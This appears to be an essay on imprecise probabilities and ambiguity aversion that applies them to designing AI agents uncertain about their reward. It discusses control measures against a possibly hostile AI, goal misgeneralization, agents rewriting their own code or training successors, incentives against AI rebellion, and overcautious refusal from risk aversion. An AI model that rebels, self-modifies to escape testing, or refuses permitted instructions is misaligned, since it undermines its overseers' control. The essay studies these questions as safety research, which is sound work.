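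A third candidate requires the person to make a plan and keep to it, so that anyone who refuses the dry bet must take the rain bet. Elga compares Sally, who has just refused the dry bet, with a version of her who was only ever offered the rain bet. Both can win $15 or lose $10, and both care only about money, so he sees no reason why only one of them should be free to refuse. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible.

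### Replies to Elga

Some philosophers accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Isaac Levi recognized that his theory permitted this and defended it. Elga finds it implausible but says he has no further argument against it.

The best-known reply is that maxmin passes the test. Elga had included it among the rules that fail, because its worst-case values for the two bets taken separately are −5 and −7.5. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended the rule by considering what a person who looks ahead would do. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the worst-case values at the second choice:

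| | Take the rain bet | Refuse the rain bet |
|---|---|---|
| After taking the dry bet | 5 | −5 |
| After refusing the dry bet | −7.5 | 0 |

Someone who takes the dry bet will therefore take the rain bet too and end up with 5, while someone who refuses the dry bet will refuse both and end up with 0. A maxmin chooser who foresees this takes both bets. Elga conceded this in his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), but added that maxmin choosers will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

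Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, works out that the reply assumes the person is certain of choosing rationally at the second step, of having the same beliefs about rain, and of remembering the first choice. Under these conditions maxmin forbids refusing both bets, while E-admissibility and maximality still allow it. Chandler also points out that Elga's premise doesn't follow from the rule against choosing an option that is worse in every state, because the person never chooses directly between taking both bets and taking neither.

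The reply also depends on advance warning. If the rain bet comes as a surprise, a maxmin chooser refuses the dry bet and then the rain bet, whereas anyone with a precise probability takes at least one of them even without warning. It isn't foolish to fail to foresee the second offer, but needing that much foresight to collect $5 is a real drawback of the maxmin policy.

Mahtani objects that people with imprecise probabilities can't predict their own bets. She compares them to someone who glimpses a jar of sweets and has to say whether it holds at least 150. The person will give an answer, but could easily have given the other one. Similarly, someone might pay 45 cents at ten o'clock for a bet that pays $1 if it rains on a distant New Year's Day, then turn down the same bet at five past. When offered the first bet, they can't predict how they will respond to the second.

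That objection is strong if a range of probabilities describes someone who wavers, but weaker if the person has adopted maxmin as a rule, since the rule makes their choices predictable. Elga might answer that the rule then sets exact prices, just as the midpoint rule does. But with maxmin the range still affects the prices. Someone with a range from 10% to 80% would pay at most $10 for the $100 rain ticket and would want at least $80 to issue one.

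People with incomplete preferences need a different reply. Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down would work, because refusing both bets is worse than taking both, so somebody who has refused the dry bet must then take the rain bet. But Elga rejects plans of this kind, and his objection has some force here because, by the second offer, the sure $5 is no longer available and taking the rain bet could lose $10.

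### Beliefs that lack grounds

The main argument for allowing ranges of probabilities is that rational beliefs need grounds as well as consistency. Under Savage's theorem, a person should act on some probability distribution, but the theorem doesn't specify which one. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) argues that someone without information can only choose a prior arbitrarily, and that if much depends on the prior, it is more rational to admit ignorance than to pretend to know.

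Gilboa and Marinacci summarize the argument as a challenge to anyone who holds a subjective probability. If there are good reasons for the number, other people should accept it too, and if there are none, it is unclear why anyone should base an important decision on it. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* describes rationality as a compromise between coherence and justification, like the compromises people make in moral dilemmas. *Rationality of belief* (2012), which has the same three authors, adds that consistency is also too weak a standard for rational belief, because someone could be perfectly consistent and still be nearly certain that the moon is hollow.

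Ellsberg's urns are a poor illustration of this argument. Gilboa and Marinacci note that the chooser's information about the two colours is completely symmetric, which makes it tempting to assign them equal probabilities. War and peace have no such symmetry. Even where symmetry seems to help, it can give conflicting answers, because nobody can spread probability evenly over both a quantity and its reciprocal, as Chandler explains. Suppose a car takes between one and two hours to cover 60 miles. The trip has an even chance of taking less than 90 minutes if every time is equally likely, but an even chance of taking less than 80 minutes if every speed from 30 to 60 miles an hour is equally likely.

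Elga could answer that he never said the evidence picks out one probability. His thesis allows two people with the same evidence to have different probabilities, as long as each person's are precise. He and the three economists therefore disagree about whether a rational person may hold a precise probability that the evidence doesn't single out.

Critics can also ask what justifies the ends of the range, since the toothpaste doesn't support 10% to 80% over 15% to 75%. This is a fair criticism, but "10% to 80%" is a weaker claim than "54%". Someone who gives the range has to defend ruling out only very low and very high chances, rather than every chance except 54%.

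### From a range to caution

The argument about grounds supports having a range, but not acting on the worst case. A person who has no grounds for putting the chance of rain at 45% also has no grounds for using 10% to value the rain bet and 80% to value the dry bet. In an extreme example from Hill, a maxmin chooser would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones than from an urn that could contain any mixture. The rule gives no weight to the possibility that the unknown urn is entirely black, though the evidence is as consistent with that as with its having no black balls.

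A narrower set of probabilities would avoid this result, but a maxmin set reflects both what a person knows and how cautious they are. Hill, like the philosopher Richard Bradley, separates the two by giving a person several nested sets of probabilities. The larger the set, the more confident the person is that it contains the right probability. The person then follows the rule that higher stakes require more confidence in a belief before it can guide the choice.

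Suppose someone is fairly confident that the chance of rain is between 45% and 55%, and very confident that it is between 20% and 80%. They are offered a bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. At these stakes, the person considers only the narrow range, where the bet's expected value is at least $1.25, so they take it. If the stakes are a thousand times higher, the person uses the wide range, where the expected value could be as low as −$5,000, so they refuse. Maxmin with a fixed range would give the same answer at both stakes if every dollar counted equally.

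This is probably the best case for caution, because it ties caution to the quality of the evidence without assuming that the worst is true. It also divides responsibilities sensibly. On climate policy, for example, scientists could supply the nested sets, and the public or its representatives could decide how much confidence a decision requires. With an ordinary maxmin set, the scientists' report would already include someone's preference for caution.

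The maxim needs a definition of "the stakes". Someone who considered each offer separately might take a thousand small bets on tomorrow's rain that add up to a large bet they would refuse. To avoid this, they would have to consider all their bets on rain together. The maxim also doesn't specify how quickly the required confidence should rise with the stakes, and evidence about the weather can't determine that.

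Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, uses alpha-maxmin to ask what caution would mean for donors who want to do the most good. In one of her examples, a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 does either one or two units of good. Under one scientific model, the first charity has a 25% chance of being the more effective kind and the second has a 75% chance. Another model reverses these numbers. Giving everything to one charity has an expected value of 2.5 or 3.5 units, depending on the model. Splitting the money has an expected value of 3 under both models, so an ambiguity-averse donor splits it. If the two charities' chances were unrelated, so that both could be low at once, splitting would not reduce the ambiguity and the donor would not have this reason to split.

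Caution about ambiguity can also conflict with caution about disasters. Buchak compares a steady programme, such as giving out mosquito nets, with one that makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. Suppose the steady programme adds one unit of good for certain. The other lowers the chance of losing 100 units by between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so its expected value is between 0.5 and 1.5 units. A donor who puts three quarters of the weight on the worst case and the rest on the best values it at 0.75 units and chooses the steady programme. A donor who is averse to known risks but neutral about ambiguity would choose the other programme, because it makes the worst outcome less likely.

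The ambiguity-averse donor's choice can change if the danger itself is ambiguous. Buchak notes that a donation may offset ambiguity already in the world. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is between 0 and 2%, and the preventive programme would eliminate it. The expected overall outcome is then between −2 and 0 with no donation, between −1 and 1 with the steady programme, and exactly 0 with the preventive programme. The same donor now values the steady programme at −0.5 and chooses prevention. An ambiguity-averse donor therefore has to decide whether to judge a donation by the difference it makes or by the overall outcome.

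## Whether an AI agent should be ambiguity-averse about its reward

Unlike a person, an AI agent gets its attitude to ambiguity from its designers, who can also change its candidate rewards, the scores those rewards give and the weight on each reward. Stuart Armstrong and Nate Soares both argue that designers who want a careful agent should change these inputs and let the agent keep averaging across the rewards.

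### Armstrong's better average

Armstrong imagines an agent that knows every variable that might matter, but not how each one matters. Some variables may be valuable in proportion to their amount. Some, like the existence of conscious minds, may be necessary for anything else to have value. Others, like suffering, may be disastrous past a certain point. Each candidate reward is one guess about how each variable matters, and the agent averages over the guesses. If three of ten possibly necessary variables are really necessary, losing one of the ten lowers the expected value of everything else by 30%. An agent that takes the minimum over the guesses acts as if all ten were necessary.

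Maximizing the minimum does the most damage when one of these conditions has already failed. Suppose one candidate reward counts a town's welfare only if its old forest is standing, another counts it regardless, and the forest has burnt down. Carrying on as usual is worth 0 under the first reward and 1,000 under the second. The alternative is a project that uses up nearly everything the town has for a one-in-a-billion chance of restoring the forest. It is worth a billionth of a point under the first reward and 1 under the second. The project has the higher minimum, so the agent chooses it and ruins the town. It would do so however much carrying on was worth under the second reward, so the loss has no limit.

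A maxmin agent would leave the town alone if its set of weightings were slightly narrower, with every weighting putting at least one part in a hundred billion on the reward that ignores the forest. The example therefore counts strongly against taking the plain minimum over candidate rewards, but only weakly against maxmin over a moderate set of weightings.

Armstrong's more general argument covers both. Anyone who prefers a cautious rule should be able to name a problem with averaging. Designers can then ask how bad the problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it, and correct the average accordingly. For example, they may prefer B to A and C because they suspect that the candidates score unfamiliar projects too highly. If they cut the scores of A and C by 30%, each averages 35 at equal weights, and the averaging agent chooses B because of the correction for that suspected error.

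The complete class theorem supports this, since it guarantees that some weighting justifies any undominated plan when the agent can commit to a lottery. But it doesn't show how to find that weighting in advance, so the 30% needs some other basis. Armstrong concedes that people may be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences, making a crude minimum safer in practice than an elaborate average. Ideally the AI would allow for this weakness, but people may be unable to program it to correct for biases in how they estimate their own biases. He still thinks the average would probably be safer, because mistakes about how many variables matter only change parts of it by a constant factor. But leaving out a variable, or failing to see that it is necessary, can be disastrous.

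### Soares's objections when the utilities are unknown

Soares would account for caution in the utilities. In *Knightian uncertainty*, he compares a sure $100 with a roll of a thousand-sided die that costs $898 on a 1 and otherwise pays $101. The die pays slightly more on average, but he takes the $100 because losing $898 would hurt more than the extra dollars would help. If the amounts were units of utility, he would choose the die at once, because they would already reflect how much the loss hurts.

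He also gives an example in which maxmin looks absurd. A tennis match between Anabel and a very unequal opponent is over. A trusted friend gives you a complicated logical sentence that is true exactly if Anabel won, and you haven't worked out whether it is true. The right probability that she won is therefore 0 or 1. If you treat both as plausible and use maxmin, you will refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one.

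This conclusion depends on inferring "both extremes are plausible" from "the answer is settled". To refuse the bet, a maxmin agent must consider it plausible that its player had less than about a one-in-a-billion chance, and nothing in the story supports that about either player. (An agent that could commit to picking the player by a coin toss would accept the bet anyway.) The same mistake would be easy to make with rewards, because the designers' intended reward is usually settled too. An agent that therefore treated every weighting as plausible would always end up with the plain minimum, however good its evidence was.

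Soares's remedy is harder to apply to candidate rewards. R1 and R2 each already include whatever they count as a loss, and no adjustment inside R1 can reflect the chance that R2 is right. Designers could apply a concave function to both rewards' scores, but the agent would then also be cautious about risks with known odds. At θ = 20, for instance, it would reject the contractor, which a multiplier agent prefers to B. The multiplier rule fits better if the designers are worried only about which reward is right.

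His argument is strongest when points under R1 and R2 both measure what the designers ultimately care about, with losses fully counted, because extra caution would then count the losses twice. But designers who could supply such a scale would already know a lot about the true reward.

Soares concludes that a fully debiased reasoner with correct utilities would maximize expected utility, and that maxmin is at best a useful habit for overconfident humans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premise that rational agency requires maximizing expected utility. They add that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable, so an agent that covers a town in pictures of smiling faces may still be coherent.

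### A true reward outside the list

All the rules so far can go wrong if the true reward is not on the list. One remedy is to make the list enormous. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst case across those models.

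They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The event can be anything that a program within a chosen complexity limit could recognize, and the designers don't have to name it. The guarantee works because the list contains models that match all experience so far but predict no reward once the event occurs. Experience can't refute such a model until the event happens, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps considering it and avoids causing the event. As in earlier examples, a far-fetched candidate is blocking an action, but here the designers want that action blocked.

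Pessimism has serious drawbacks. The true model must still be on the agent's list, which makes the calculation intractable in the general case. Pessimism also discourages exploration, so the agent needs a mentor who sometimes acts on its behalf. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less often. Their agent also observes its reward as it acts, unlike an agent choosing between R1 and R2.

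With a short list of rewards, caution can help only indirectly. R1 and R2 tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, where an unlisted reward is also more likely to matter. An agent that chooses B because R1 and R2 agree about it may therefore avoid a danger that neither accounts for. It is reasonable to hope for this, but it won't happen when the listed rewards share an error, as with the five reward models that all give high scores to the smiling faces.

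### Strong optimization

An agent that searches widely will find the options that a wrong candidate reward overrates. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing virtually any fixed reward over outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is harmless. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably just fall over, while a superintelligent one that maximizes an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world. Specifying a safe reward would require an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want.

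Combining candidate rewards doesn't avoid this problem. The average of R1 and R2 is also a fixed reward over outcomes, and so is the lower of their two scores for each outcome. Maxmin over expected scores is harder to classify, because the weights on R1 and R2 that justify its choice change with the available options, but it uses no more information about the designers' wishes than R1 and R2 contain. Caution about the reward doesn't replace limiting the agent's capabilities, which Marklund and colleagues find both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes when the limit is set correctly.

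Ambiguity aversion can, however, make a given amount of search safer. Suppose each of two candidate reward functions greatly overrates one project in a hundred, and their errors are independent. Among a thousand projects, about twenty will be overrated by at least one candidate, and any of these could have the highest average score. Both candidates overrate the same project only once in ten thousand, so usually none of the thousand projects will have an inflated minimum score. But if the agent searches a million projects, it will find about a hundred that both candidates overrate.

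### Errors that nobody can undo

Even without ambiguity aversion, an averaging agent has some reason to avoid irreversible errors. Suppose the agent could wait a year, learn whether R1 or R2 is true, and then do A or C accordingly. With equal weights on R1 and R2, it would expect 90 points from waiting and 50 from acting now, so it would wait unless the delay reduced its reward by more than 40 points.

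This reason to defer disappears once the agent is certain of its supervisor's utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a robot that can act, do nothing or defer to a human supervisor. If the supervisor sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain of the supervisor's utility, deferring is never the best choice. If the robot is uncertain, deferring is best when its expected value is at least as high as that of acting or doing nothing.

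The dangerous case is thus an averaging agent that has wrongly become confident of R1. It will place no value on waiting, and it may do something permanent. A rule guards against this if at least one of its plausible weightings gives R2 substantial weight, provided the agent doesn't also avoid partial answers, as the maxmin agent with options F and G did.

### The designers' problem

An agent's starting weights are part of its program, so designers who judged the program by its expected score under those weights would be relying on part of what they were testing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore judge an agent by the designers' uncertainty instead of the agent's. By this standard, designers who average over possibilities may have good reason to build an agent that doesn't, if they expect its weights or scores to be badly wrong.

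Designers can also use a cautious rule in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. If it is elsewhere in only 1% of the mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner instead of seeking the cheese gets at least 99% of the possible reward, and training that maximizes the average may stop there. Training that minimizes the largest regret instead looks for mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, which are the ones with the cheese elsewhere.

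They prove that a policy close enough to the minimax-regret optimum is nearly optimal for any later mix of mazes. In their experiments, regret-based methods were better than standard training at keeping the mouse from learning the wrong goal, though they still failed in some cases. Maximizing the minimum score is less reliable. If the cheese in one maze is walled off, every mouse scores 0 there, so the minimum is 0 whatever the mouse has learned. The mouse's regret in that maze is also 0, so regret-based training focuses on other mazes.

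This is a good use of worst-case reasoning, but it requires the designers to reward the right behaviour in the unusual mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. The method helps designers who can recognize success in any situation but can't foresee every situation.

A designer may also have to decide how far to trust an agent that is already built. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) model an AI that chooses which patients to treat. The designer scores 1 for each treated patient who benefits, −1 for each treated patient who doesn't, and 0 for each untreated patient. The AI may be trying to maximize or minimize this score. As a safeguard, the designer fixes the share of each group of patients that the AI may treat.

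Suppose the treatment helps 30% of a group. Without the AI, the designer's best policy is to treat nobody, which scores 0. If the AI may treat 30% of the group, a friendly AI picks exactly the patients who benefit, for an average of 0.3 per member of the group, and a hostile one picks only patients who don't, for −0.3. In this basic case, raising the best outcome lowers the worst by the same amount. A designer who uses the Hurwicz rule therefore has no reason to delegate partially, and should delegate fully if α, the weight on the worst case, is below 1/2, and not at all if it is above.

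Limiting the AI's information improves the trade-off between the best and worst cases. Suppose the designer supplies only data that can put a patient's chance of benefiting as high as 100% but never below 20%. By Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, the designer should then let the AI treat 12.5% of the group. The best case is 0.125, and the worst is −0.075, because even a hostile AI can do no worse than pick patients with a 20% chance. Delegating is now worthwhile for any α below 0.625.

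A hostile AI is a pessimistic model of an agent with the wrong reward. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference with a designer who is building a city in Minecraft and has a phobia of spiders. A world arranged without regard to the designer's wishes might be a jumble of blocks. The worst possible world would be a city of giant spiders, and building it would take someone who knows the designer's fears and wants to exploit them. In the medical example, an AI whose goal had nothing to do with health would in effect pick patients at random, for an average of −0.12. The designer would then be risking a loss of 0.12 to gain 0.3, and should delegate fully unless the weight on the bad case exceeded about 0.71.

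### What caution costs

Caution can stop an agent from acting at all. Suppose one candidate reward function values improvements to the town and another values keeping it as it is, and the weight on each may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A maxmin agent will undertake a project only if its gain under one candidate, relative to doing nothing, is more than four times its loss under the other. This may be sensible for a plan to demolish the town hall, but it would also block many useful repairs. Soares points out that inaction is also a choice, and the agent's caution doesn't improve the consequences of inaction.

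A single extreme candidate can have the same effect, as when one far-fetched reward leads the agent to reject B. This can also happen under averaging, because a low enough score can dominate the average even if its weight is tiny. Designers therefore need to limit the scores under either rule, though the need is more urgent under the cautious one.

The agent may also want to replace its decision rule. A maxmin agent that foresees abandoning the 3/8 lottery after the draw could gain 10 points by rewriting itself to carry out the result of the draw. An AI agent may be able to do this by editing its code or training a successor, whereas a person could only resolve to follow through. The new agent would keep to the old agent's plans, but designers who had tested the old one might not know how the new one would act in a situation that nobody had planned for. An averaging agent that updates by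 Bayes' rule has no such motive to rewrite itself. Infra-Bayesian updating also removes the motive, because the agent keeps to its original plan.

### Caution about money

Ambiguity aversion can appear in an AI system without anyone choosing it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked language models to choose between a gamble with known even odds and an urn with unknown odds. Most of the models chose the known gamble nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. This doesn't show how strong the preference is, because a model that was indifferent between the two but always broke ties in favour of the known odds would give the same answers. The uncertainty was also about the odds of winning money, and a model might behave quite differently when it is unsure what its designers want.

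Risk aversion over resources is a different kind of caution, and some researchers want to train it into AIs deliberately. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α now measures aversion to risk. Such an AI would prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The purpose is to make rebellion unattractive to an AI that has turned out to have the wrong goals. With α = 0.01, an AI that gave a rebellion a 50% chance of success, and gave its developers a 51% chance of keeping their promises, would cooperate for about $394, even if a successful rebellion would win it the whole universe.

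Multiplier preferences use the same exponential, but here it applies to dollars and known odds instead of scores and candidate rewards. The AI remains an expected-utility maximizer, so Forethought expects its preferences to be stable when it reflects on them. The point of the proposal is that the AI's caution doesn't depend on having the right reward. For the same reason, this caution would not help an agent choose between pictures of smiling faces and medical care if both had the same effect on its wealth.

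One difficulty with the proposal is that an AI that was risk-averse about human welfare might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe. Risk aversion learned from gambles of under $1,000 also might not carry over to a chance of taking over the world, although Forethought reports early experiments in which it generalized substantially but imperfectly to very high stakes.

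### When to average and when to be cautious

Only the decisions in which an averaging agent and a cautious one would choose differently matter for the comparison. Suppose the averaging agent would do A, worth 50 at equal weights, and the cautious agent would do B, worth 40. There is also a chance x that the true reward is one nobody listed, under which A scores −1,000 and B still scores 40. The cautious agent is the better design if

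1,040x > 10(1 − x),

which holds when x is above about 1%. If people would notice the mistake and take the pictures down, so that A ended up only 20 points worse than B, x would have to be above one third.

The case for caution is therefore strongest when an agent searches hard through unfamiliar options, its mistakes are permanent, and it loses little by holding back. Disagreement among the candidates must also actually indicate danger, because otherwise the cautious agent gives up the 10 points without avoiding the disaster. Averaging is better when the tasks resemble the training examples, people can correct mistakes, and the agent would lose a lot by delaying.

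If the designers can say which scores are too high and roughly by how much, they should follow Armstrong and correct the average. A cautious rule is most useful to designers who have good reason to distrust the scores but can't say where they are wrong. They should still keep the set of weightings moderate, put the candidates on a common scale, and let the agent ask which reward they meant before it does anything permanent.
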